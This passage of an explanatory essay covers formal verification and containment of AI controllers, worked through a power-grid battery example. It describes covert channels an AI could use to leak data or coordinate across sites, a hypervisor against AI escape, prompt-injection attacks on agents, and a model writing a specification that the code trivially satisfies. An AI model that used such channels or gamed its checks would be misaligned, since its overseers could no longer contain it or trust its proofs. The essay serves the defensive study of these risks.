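Lampson's covert channels are still a problem, and modern processors have added new ones. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. If two programs share a cache, each can displace the other's data. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) shows how one program can detect that its own memory access has slowed and infer which part of memory the other has used, without reading any of the other's data. Two programs can also create these delays deliberately to communicate.

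An operating system could prevent this by clearing the cache and similar components whenever it switches programs. But Sison reports that the researcher Qian Ge tested processors from the two main families, x86 and Arm, and found that they lacked instructions for clearing many of these components, which made some timing channels impossible to close.

The battery AI could leak information more simply, through its one permitted command, which anyone who can measure the load on the line can see. Suppose it may choose any rate from 0 to 40 MW in steps of 0.1 MW. Each command then has 401 possible values and can carry about 8.6 bits of information (log₂ 401). At one command a minute, this comes to about 1,550 bytes a day, or a couple of hundred words. With steps of 5 MW and one command every 15 minutes, the total falls to 38 bytes a day. The leak wouldn't harm the line, but it would matter if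 copies of the AI at a thousand sites used it to coordinate.

### A hypervisor for hostile AI

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a hypervisor designed for an AI that studies its container to escape. The main idea is that the AI and the hypervisor should share as little hardware as possible. Some of the processor's cores run only the AI and others run only the hypervisor, which has its own memory. No wires lead from the AI's cores to that memory. But the hypervisor has almost complete access to the AI. It can freeze the AI, read or change its memory, wipe its caches and cut its power. It also prevents the running AI from creating new executable code.

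To use any outside device, the AI writes a request in a small region of shared memory and signals the hypervisor, which examines the request and operates the device itself. The hardware limits how often the AI can signal, so the AI can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the "standard" level the AI works normally under these rules, and on "probation" it has fewer inputs or outputs, or more logging. "Severed" cuts off all its channels but leaves it powered up for inspection. "Offline" switches everything off and physically disconnects the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and "immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flooding or other means. If the hypervisor and its control console lose contact, the system goes offline.

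The hypervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but cannot relax it. Seven human administrators can do either, with five votes needed to relax it and three to tighten it. An AI would therefore have to persuade five of them to gain more freedom. It would also have to persuade five to prevent a tightening, because any three administrators can impose one.

Guillotine is a proposal with no prototype or test results. Its weakest part is probably the detector that decides when the AI is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box, yet they include it among the parts that have to work. Their shutdown mechanism is very well designed, but they don't settle what counts as misbehaviour, and so when to use it. Shutting down the AI is also safe only in jobs that can wait, such as charging batteries. An AI that balances the grid would need a replacement at once.

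### Verified isolation under attack

Mickens and colleagues want mathematical proof that their hypervisor's software is correct, and cite seL4 as a precedent. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. A program running on it can act on an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and its permitted uses. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more.

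The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. Further proofs show that a component can change only what its capabilities allow and can never gain more authority than the system's access policy permits. In suitable configurations, secret data also cannot leak from one component to another, except through timing.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The hardware has to work as its formal model predicts. About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code lie outside the proof. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. This is a long list, but an engineer can check a few specific items far more thoroughly than a whole operating system.

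DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this kind of isolation in a programme called HACMS, on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry pilots. It hired professional hackers as a "red team" and gave them the source code and all the documentation. They had to attack remotely, and the programme assumed the hardware was correct. They had six weeks with each vehicle before the programme changed anything, and they found serious flaws in all of them. They took control of the quadcopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the seL4 team, reports that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

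Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, with tools that rule out common types of flaw. They proved that the software would drop any message that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

The next test is closer to AI containment because the attacker started inside. The researchers used seL4 to divide the computer that handles communications and flight plans into two partitions. One held the critical software. The red team received full control of the other, which ran ordinary Linux with a camera application. After six weeks, the team had not broken out of its partition or disturbed the flight of either vehicle. During one quadcopter flight, it completely wrecked the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working. In February 2017, the helicopter flew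 a planned course with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) records that hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the quadcopter too.

This record is impressive, but the attackers were people with six weeks to work. AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in infrastructure software by themselves, as *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) notes, and they don't get tired. The proofs therefore matter more than the tests, because they hold for any attacker as long as their assumptions do. The tests were mainly useful for checking whether the engineers had missed an assumption. But the proofs covered only the kernel and its configuration, and the argument that this made the whole aircraft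 secure was still informal.

From inside the isolated camera partition, the attackers could only send false data to the rest of the aircraft, so the software receiving that data had to check it.

### Containment verification

seL4 can ensure that the battery AI's messages reach the gate and nothing else. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that the gate then handles them correctly. Their subject is the agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns an AI's output into actions such as opening a file. They replace the AI in the proof with what they call a havoc oracle, a procedure with no content that may return any value of the right type. The proof then has to work for every value, so it needs no assumption about how clever the AI is or what it wants.

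They describe the software by its possible states, the actions *a* that the AI can send, and the boundary events *e*, which are the effects that leave the software. The notation

*s* —*a*/*e*→ *s*′

means that when the software is in state *s* and receives action *a*, it may emit event *e* and move to state *s*′. It must have some response to every action. If it rejects one, the event is "no effect". A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is a rule that each such step either satisfies or breaks.

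Proving the policy directly for real software is hard, so Moon and Varshney first prove it for a simple abstract model, with states *m*, events *f* and a policy Π\* of its own. They then show that the software refines the model. For this they need a relation *R* that pairs states of the model with states of the software, and a relation *Q* that pairs their events, such that:

1. The two starting states are a pair under *R*.
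2. Whenever *m* and *s* are a pair and the software can take a step *s* —*a*/*e*→ *s*′, the model can take a step *m* —*a*/*f*→ *m*′ with the same action, where *m*′ and *s*′ are again a pair under *R*, and *f* and *e* are a pair under *Q*.
3. If the model's step satisfies Π\*, the software's matching step satisfies Π.

The theorem states that if the model obeys its policy whatever actions arrive, and the software refines the model, then the software obeys its own policy whatever the AI sends. In symbols, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every run of the software on that sequence,

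Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds for all *i* ≥ 0.

The proof goes step by step along any run of the software. By condition 1, the starting states of the software and the model are a pair. By condition 2, when the software takes a step on the AI's first action, the model can take a step on the same action so that the resulting states are again a pair. Repeating this for each later action gives a complete run of the model on exactly the actions that the AI sent. The model obeys its policy on every run, including this one, so by condition 3 the software obeys the policy too. The proof uses nothing about the AI except the list of actions it sent, and it works for any such list.

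The battery site has one action, "charge at *b* MW", where *b* can be any number that fits the message format. The policy in this example is the fixed cap of 20 MW. The model stores the current rate. If *b* is between 0 and 20, it emits "set the rate to *b*", and otherwise it emits "no effect", so it clearly obeys the policy. The real software works in kilowatts, so *R* pairs a rate of 15 MW in the model with a stored value of 15,000, and *Q* pairs the events in the same way. The model's rate and the software's stored value both start at zero. It remains to prove condition 2, that for every *b* the software sends a rate to the batteries only when the model emits one, and that it sends the same rate.

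Suppose that, because of a programming mistake, the software copies the requested number into a 16-bit field, checks the copy, and sends the original to the batteries. The field can hold numbers only up to 65,535, after which it starts again from zero. A request for 70 MW, or 70,000 kW, becomes 4,464 in the copy and passes the check, so the software orders the batteries to charge at 70 MW. A tester who tried every rate up to 65 MW would never see the fault. The proof would fail, however, because the model requires that a request to charge at 70 MW have no effect.

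### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines that runs an AI agent as a series of linked steps. The agent could send four kinds of action. The policy allowed it to read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny also translates the verified program into Python.

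Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two small applications, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 11 person-years, though a kernel is a far harder target than PocketFlow.

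An AI can write a specification that the code trivially satisfies by describing whatever the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it derived the safety property. They also added three automatic checks: the specification had to be well formed, a version of the proof with its main content removed had to fail, and a version with a planted error had to fail.

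For comparison, they repeated the runs with the code visible, which exposed a weakness in such proofs. The second application had a list of documents that the agent was allowed to read, but the standard template for safety properties covered only tools. With the code hidden, the model treated documents as tools, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. With the code visible, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the tool record empty. The rule was then true only because there were no tool calls. The specification still passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, although no rule governed which documents the agent could read.

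People still have to trust the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the relations *R* and *Q*, since a bad choice of either relation can make a correct proof useless. The theorem applies to a formal description of the program, not to the running Python. Moon and Varshney only tested the Python, with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

The code that converts the AI's raw output into one of the four actions is also unverified. DARPA estimates that about 80 per cent of the software vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue involve parsing, the conversion of outside input into a program's own data, and HACMS verified its parsers for that reason. The battery site can largely avoid the problem because a charging rate fits in two bytes, so there is hardly anything to parse.

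### Whether every effect passes through the interface

The theorem covers only the events in its description of the software. To conclude anything about the world, Moon and Varshney have to assume that every outside effect the AI can cause passes through the interface and appears as one of those events. They call this assumption "effect exclusivity". A flaw in Python, the operating system or the hardware could violate it, so they recommend a sandbox underneath. But they rank a sandbox as offering only an empirical guarantee, and a universal guarantee that depends on the sandbox can be no stronger than that.

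Running the framework on seL4 would help. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a prototype in which each AI agent and each tool has its own compartment, and the kernel decides which agents may call which tools. The prototype is not yet verified. Alhindi used a test build on an emulated processor, which the proofs do not cover, and the agents reached their language model through a relay outside seL4.

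Better software would not settle the physical side of the assumption. The battery AI's computer may have a maintenance port, or a log where the AI can write free text for engineers, and either would be a second interface. The computer also uses electricity. If the AI runs in a large data centre fed by the same 100 MW line, it could raise the load by many megawatts just by computing more, without sending the gate a command. No proof about the gate's code can rule this out, so someone has to inspect the site, list everything that connects the AI to its surroundings, and repeat the inspection whenever the equipment changes.

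Limits on AI agents have already failed in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had behaved in unintended ways on outside websites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

### Permitted commands that do harm

Alhindi also measured how much harm remains possible when the isolation works, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 48 per cent of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7 per cent of the time when it held capabilities only for the functions its task required. The kernel blocked all 2,095 of the fooled agent's attempts to call functions for which it held no capability.

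Alhindi then replaced the language model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. 248 attacks succeeded when all functions were available. The kernel stopped 181 of them when it allowed only the restricted set, and the other 67 succeeded using only functions the task required. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment function, and permission to use it does not restrict who receives the money. These figures are a best case because Alhindi took the list of functions for each task from the benchmark's own solutions. Someone who had to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

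The same problem is worse for the repair planner. "Take this line out of service on Tuesday" is a valid order, but it may be a very bad one if a neighbouring line is already down. Moon and Varshney's method also excludes any property that depends on the meaning of what the AI writes, such as whether the reason it gives the crew is true.

At the battery site, an engineer who wants to use more of the line than the 20 MW cap permits might set a policy that allows any rate up to 100 MW minus the latest reading of other demand. The gate would then correctly approve 40 MW when other demand is 60 MW. If that demand later rises and the AI sends no new command, the gate has nothing to check, and the line overloads even though every command satisfied the policy. To prevent this, the gate would have to allow for how demand may change before the next command, which requires a model of more than its own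 software.

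## Checking each action against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a design for a gate that has to predict an action's effects. A separate mathematical model describes what may happen next, and the AI can act only after a program has checked a proof that the action is safe according to the model. This combination, the gatekeeper, has three parts.

### World model, specification, verifier

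The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. At the battery site, it could consist of one equation and one fact: the load on the line equals the charging rate plus customers' demand, and that demand stays between 60 and 80 MW. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in this case a load of no more than 100 MW. The verifier is a program that checks proofs. It contains no engineering knowledge, because it only tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

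A request passes through the gatekeeper like this:

1. The AI asks to charge at *b* MW, and it or another AI supplies a proof that this is safe.
2. The world model, updated with the latest meter readings, gives every load that the action could lead to.
3. The safety specification turns the question into a precise claim, that none of those loads exceeds 100 MW.
4. The verifier checks the proof of that claim. If the proof is valid, the command goes to the batteries.
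5. If the proof fails or never arrives, the batteries stay at a setting that somebody has already shown to be safe.

AI may do much of the work around the verifier too. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA, one AI helps engineers write the world model and the specification, another searches for proofs, and a third, the controller, is trained so that proofs about it are easier to find. People have to audit the world model, because every later step relies on it.

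The alternative is to understand the controller well enough to prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this is often harder than checking each action against a model of the world. They compare it to chess, where the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well. Similarly, the physics of a power line fits on a page, while a neural network that trades electricity overnight may have billions of parameters.

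Engineers can prove in advance that the whole controller is safe, or check each action as it arrives. An advance proof covers every situation, but the number of cases may grow exponentially. Checking actions as they arrive involves only the present case, but each check has to finish in time, which on a power grid may mean within seconds.

A specification also differs from the scores developers use to train AI systems. An AI that earned points for every megawatt of line capacity it kept free would always have a reason to free up one more. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going beyond it.

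### Why 20 MW passes and 25 MW does not

Suppose that nobody will put odds on the town's demand, and the engineers know only that it will stay between 60 and 80 MW all night. Uncertainty of this kind, a range without probabilities, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The verifier then needs a proof that

*b* + *D* ≤ 100 for every *D* from 60 to 80.

The left side is largest when *D* is 80, so the claim is true exactly when *b* ≤ 20. A request for 20 MW comes with a one-line proof and passes. The gatekeeper refuses a request for 25 MW, because 25 + 80 = 105. It refuses even if the AI correctly predicts that demand will stay at 62 MW all night, because the proof must hold for demand as high as 80 MW.

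Ranges are especially useful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict and even harder to assign probabilities to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for each of them. For the repair planner, a model could allow for a crew finishing on any day from Tuesday to Friday, or not turning up. An order to take a line out of service would pass only if the grid could cope in every case.

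The range from 60 to 80 MW represents the combined demand of thousands of kettles, shops and heat pumps. It is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can occur and may include some that cannot. A model has this property if, whatever situation the real system starts in and however long it runs, the result, described in the model's terms, is among the outcomes the model allows. The battery model allows demand to jump from 60 to 80 MW in a second, which no town could manage. This error may make the battery charge more slowly than it safely could, but it does not put the line at risk. If the town could reach 83 MW, however, the model would be unsound, and 20 MW of charging could overload the line even though the proof contained no mistake.

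The closer to a limit an operator wants to work, the more capacity a safety margin takes away. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested gates on a simulated local network with 123 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The requests were to let solar panels export more power, which raises the voltage. One gate computed the resulting voltages from its best estimate of the state of the network. With data that had not been tampered with, it wrongly approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the safe ones. Adding a margin of half a per cent below the voltage limit made it reject 51 per cent of the safe requests, and a margin of 1 per cent made it reject all of them. Xia had deliberately placed every safe request within 1 per cent of the limit, so the gate would reject fewer safe requests on an ordinary day, although operators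 have the most to gain from a clever AI when they work close to the limit.

### A rule with odds in it

Engineers can normally learn more from a town's records than that demand lies between 60 and 80 MW. Suppose the records show that the evening peak follows a bell curve with a mean of 68 MW and a standard deviation of 2 MW. The engineers could then replace "never above 100 MW" with "at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of going above 100 MW this evening". The peak exceeds 74.2 MW, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, on only one evening in a thousand, so the AI may charge at up to 25.8 MW. The request for 25 MW now passes, with a 0.02 per cent chance of an overload.

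Suppose next that the forecasters trust the shape of the curve but know only that its mean is between 66 and 70 MW, and assign no probabilities within that range. The chance of an overload for 25 MW could then be anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 1,000. A sound gatekeeper has to assume the worst case, so it refuses 25 MW and allows at most 23.8 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition covers both kinds of uncertainty. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution represents known odds, and the set represents doubt about which distribution is right. In the example, the set contains one bell curve for each mean from 66 to 70. A specification gives each combination of a policy *π* (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a model *m* a value between 0 and 1, such as the worst-case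 probability of an overload. The verifier calculates or bounds that value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the value lies in a permitted set, here the numbers from 0 to 0.001.

A chance of 1 in 1,000 each evening means an overload about every three years, which is too often for a line that supplies a town. If the engineers tighten the rule to one in a billion, the gatekeeper has to allow for a peak six standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is known to be exactly 68 MW, that peak is 80 MW, and the permitted charging rate falls back to 20 MW, the same as without the forecast. The engineers would also be relying on the far edge of the bell curve, where the town's records contain no evenings. Probabilistic rules are therefore most useful where an occasional failure is tolerable.

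ARIA's plan suggested a subtler rule for harm to people, which would limit the probability that the AI's controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. This is sensible at the battery site, where the AI shouldn't be blamed when a storm brings the line down. But the rule would also excuse the repair planner if it never sent anyone to cut back a tree.

### Approval that runs out

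A gatekeeper can recover some of the lost capacity by approving actions for a short time only. Suppose the engineers can also show that other demand never rises by more than half a megawatt a minute. If the meter reads *d* now, demand in *t* minutes will be at most *d* + 0.5*t*, and never more than 80. An approval that lasts *t* minutes can therefore allow

*b* ≤ 100 − min(80, *d* + 0.5*t*).

With a reading of 62 MW, the gatekeeper can approve charging at 33 MW for ten minutes or at 25 MW for 26 minutes, though it had to refuse 25 MW when the approval would have lasted the whole night. When the approval expires, a timer at the batteries cuts the charging rate to 20 MW, which is safe at any demand in the range, unless the gatekeeper has issued a new approval based on a new reading. The timer therefore makes the site safe if the AI crashes or the verifier runs out of time, even if nobody notices.

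Dalrymple and colleagues also propose time limits for whole deployments. An AI would run for a fixed period, then shut down or move to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify because the proof has to cover fewer possible futures. Where stopping is dangerous, a backup controller has to take over. Expiry helps less when an action's effects outlast the approval. For example, a transformer that the repair planner had removed on Thursday will still be out of service after the planner's authority ends on Friday.

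Renewing an approval is also a chance to correct the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of error is at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ over *n* steps. If a battery model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in any quarter of an hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.7 per cent over an eight-hour night, but only 31 per cent over a year of such nights. Renewing the approval every ten minutes changes these figures only if someone also compares the model's predictions with the meter readings.

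### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
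| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some of the concepts | An automatic search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None: the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states as well |
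| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

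They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above. For the specification and the world model, the highest level is not always the best target. Nobody could write the level 7 specification, and a level 5 world model suits only rules that hold whatever the world is like, such as "never send a command above 20 MW". Moon and Varshney's proofs about software are of this kind.

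One system can mix levels. The battery site might combine a level 4 model of the line, an audited level 3 forecast of the town's demand, a hand-written level 3 rule and a level 10 verifier. A repair planner would need models of weather, trees and crews, and engineers would probably have to train these on data, at level 2 or 3. A level 10 proof about the repair planner would still depend on the model of the trees.

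### Certificates

The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding them takes some work, but anyone can check in a minute that they multiply to 8,051. They are a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and that proves a property holds. Certificates let a gatekeeper use proofs from an untrusted AI, because a false certificate fails the check wherever it came from.

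For physical systems, a common type is the barrier function. Suppose that the line, when it carries its full 100 MW, settles at 50 degrees above the temperature of the air. Let *T* be its actual temperature above the air and *r* the load as a fraction of 100 MW. The line then warms or cools at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = (50*r*² − *T*)/*τ*,

where *τ* is a constant that says how slowly the line responds. The engineers want a proof that *T* never exceeds 50. Take the function *B* = *T* − 50. It is negative or zero in every safe state, including the starting state, and positive in every unsafe one. It remains to show that *B* cannot rise through zero. At *B* = 0 the temperature is exactly 50, and the equation gives a rate of change of 50(*r*² − 1)/*τ*, which is zero or negative as long as *r* is at most 1. So if the gatekeeper keeps the load within 100 MW, the line can never overheat. The proof covers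 every possible evening, although it examines the line at only one temperature.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls until the system comes to rest, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a sticky bowl. Under a steady load, the line settles at *T* = 50*r*², and the function *V* = (*T* − 50*r*²)² falls at the rate 2*V*/*τ* as the line approaches that value. Grid operators want similar assurance that frequency will settle after a large generator fails.

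A certificate can also bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. One type, called a supermartingale, is a quantity that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average. If it starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001.

These functions were easy to guess for a single line. For a grid with hundreds of generators and a neural network in control, Ammann considers writing one by hand hopeless and proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A checker tests whether the second network meets the conditions throughout the region of interest. If it fails anywhere, the checker returns a counterexample, and training continues with it added.

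Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the AI. Checking a neural certificate takes much more code, because the software has to show that a learned function behaves properly at every one of infinitely many points. Checking the certificate is still easier than finding it, but people have to trust a larger program.

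AI has made proofs much easier to find, at least for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs in the process that had gone undetected for years.

### Proofs about neural networks on test grids

Every few minutes, grid operators solve a problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking any limit on voltages, lines or generators. The full version, for alternating current, is slow to solve. A neural network trained on past solutions can estimate thousands of solutions in the time a conventional program takes to find one, but any of its answers might break a limit.

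Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, set out to bound the worst violation over every pattern of demand in a continuous range, which no number of tests could do. Their method passes the whole range through the network at once. A toy example shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a network sets the charging rate from the town's demand *d*. One unit outputs *d* − 60 and another outputs 80 − *d*, or zero if the result would be negative. The network adds the two outputs, so for any demand from 60 to 80 MW, the answer is exactly 20 MW. But a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that each unit can output anything from 0 to 20 MW. It therefore can't rule out a total of 40 MW, and it rejects a safe network.

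The verifier can tighten the bound in two ways. It can split the range of demand into twenty pieces of 1 MW and treat each separately, which lowers the upper bound to 21 MW. It can also carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that (*d* − 60) + (80 − *d*) simplifies to exactly 20 MW. Giraud and colleagues used the second method, with linear bounds. In a large network these bounds are no longer exact, because the network's units switch on and off within the range, but they are quick enough to calculate during training. They therefore trained the network to reduce its worst violation as well as its average error.

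The choice of what the network predicts also mattered. One design predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the voltages and line flows by repeated approximation, which standard verification methods cannot handle. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus directly. The flow on a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can check each line's limit using a small part of the network.

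Giraud and colleagues tested systems of 57 to 793 buses and were the first to verify all the operating limits of large networks of this type. Verifying a limit here means calculating a certified ceiling on how badly the network could ever break it. Their training reduced the worst violations substantially, but a ceiling above zero still permits a violation. The predicted voltages may also imply a slightly different demand from the real one, and Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 per cent across the system. On a 10,000 MW grid that is 100 MW, as much as the line in the battery example can carry.

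These proofs also concern only the grid's steady state. They show that a set of voltages and flows is acceptable, but not that the grid can reach it without its frequency swinging too far. To prove that, engineers would need something like a Lyapunov function for the grid and its controller together. Ammann warns that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", so she hopes neural certificates will work instead.

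Systems built on language models mostly just simulate their actions. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that propose fixes for problems in a power network and test them in a simulated copy. A validator checks that the plan has solved the problem without creating new ones, and the software undoes any plan that doesn't improve the copy. This is a sensible precaution, but each simulation covers only one set of conditions, so testing a plan with 60 MW of other demand doesn't show that it would work with 80 MW.

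### ARIA's attempt to build one

The most ambitious attempt to build complete gatekeepers is Safeguarded AI, for which ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years. The programme had three technical areas, each aimed at a reason for doubting the idea:

- The first was to build languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, because sceptics thought it impossible to specify real-world safety formally.
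- The second, machine learning, was to show that a controller with proven safety bounds could outperform ordinary ones, at least in simulation.
- The third was to find organisations that would use such a system, on the view that the economy might otherwise just adopt mainstream AI.

ARIA started work on applications early so that the toolmakers would know what users needed. Its August 2024 call for proposals offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, which were to write test problems and draft models by hand. A second phase, worth about £8 million, would fund two to four teams to work towards a product. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using a safeguarded AI in practice by 2028.

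SAGEflex, the Oxford project on coordinating household batteries, vehicles and heat pumps, was one of the pilots. It planned a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to work with a gatekeeper. The two main results PSAL lists from 2026 are a method for training large numbers of devices to cooperate within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to cap their processors' power from moment to moment. PSAL reports no safety proof for either result.

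Another pilot resembles the repair planner. Britain spends £1.5 billion a year maintaining 100,000 bridges and other structures on its roads and railways, according to Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*. Mind Foundry and its partner, the engineering firm WSP, want AI agents to track the condition of these structures and plan their maintenance. Mind Foundry's figures, such as a 48 per cent cost saving for WSP, come from an inspection tool it already sells and don't show whether an AI's maintenance plans would be safe. A third team, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that SAILS interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models. This is close to what the first phase asked for.

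In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had set aside £18 million to fund a single non-profit organisation. Up to five teams had already received funding to prepare full proposals. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought most of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then also dropped the second phase of the infrastructure projects, though it let the pilots finish, and redirected the applications area towards cybersecurity.

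Dalrymple's bet that the market would supply the cancelled work looks good for proof search. Anthropic proved its 123 libraries within a year of the decision, using its own models and without ARIA's money. It is less clear that the market will supply the rest, which included training controllers so that proofs about them are possible. AI companies have strong reasons to want verified software, but fewer to want a verified substation controller.

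Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the programme thesis of May 2026, which has two technical areas, tooling and applications. The £18 million has moved to tooling, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann explains that ARIA has lost confidence that countries will agree on gatekeepers in time, and now puts more weight on making society resilient. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each result.

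Much of the tooling is still theoretical. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. One group at Birmingham is working on supermartingale certificates, and others on the mathematics of combining models. The software platform is meant to let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, but Ammann mostly describes what it should be able to do.

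An engineer could build a gatekeeper for the battery site today, since existing proof checkers can handle *b* + *D* ≤ 100 and existing grid models can supply the physics. For a regional grid, the engineer could get certified bounds on a neural network's steady-state answers, at least at the scale of the test systems, but no ready-made proof that the grid would remain stable under the network's control. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. At the battery site, the most important assumption is that other demand never exceeds 80 MW, which no verifier can check.

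## Handing control to a simpler system before a limit is reached

Nobody has yet proved that a regional grid would stay stable with a neural network in charge. An operator may not need that proof if a simpler, well-understood controller can always take over before anything breaks. Engineers have to show that this fallback controller can return the system to safety from any state in a certain set, and that it takes over before the AI can move the system out of that set. Neither claim depends on what the AI is planning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach for learned controllers that are too complicated to verify completely.

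### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version, Simplex, came out of work on upgrading old industrial computers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that refused a proven improvement to its process because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running copies of the program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because the old copies would outvote the new ones if engineers upgraded only a few, and a bug in the new version would decide the result if they upgraded most.

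Simplex instead pairs two different controllers. An advanced controller, which may contain any fault, normally runs the plant. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module monitors the plant's state and switches between the two controllers. Sha and colleagues distinguished operational states, which are needed for normal work, from mishaps, which involve damage or injury, and placed hazardous states between them. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap.

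In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explained the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program tries to sort the list first. It can rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a timer limits how long it can take. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow, verified one sorts the list, so the final answer is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

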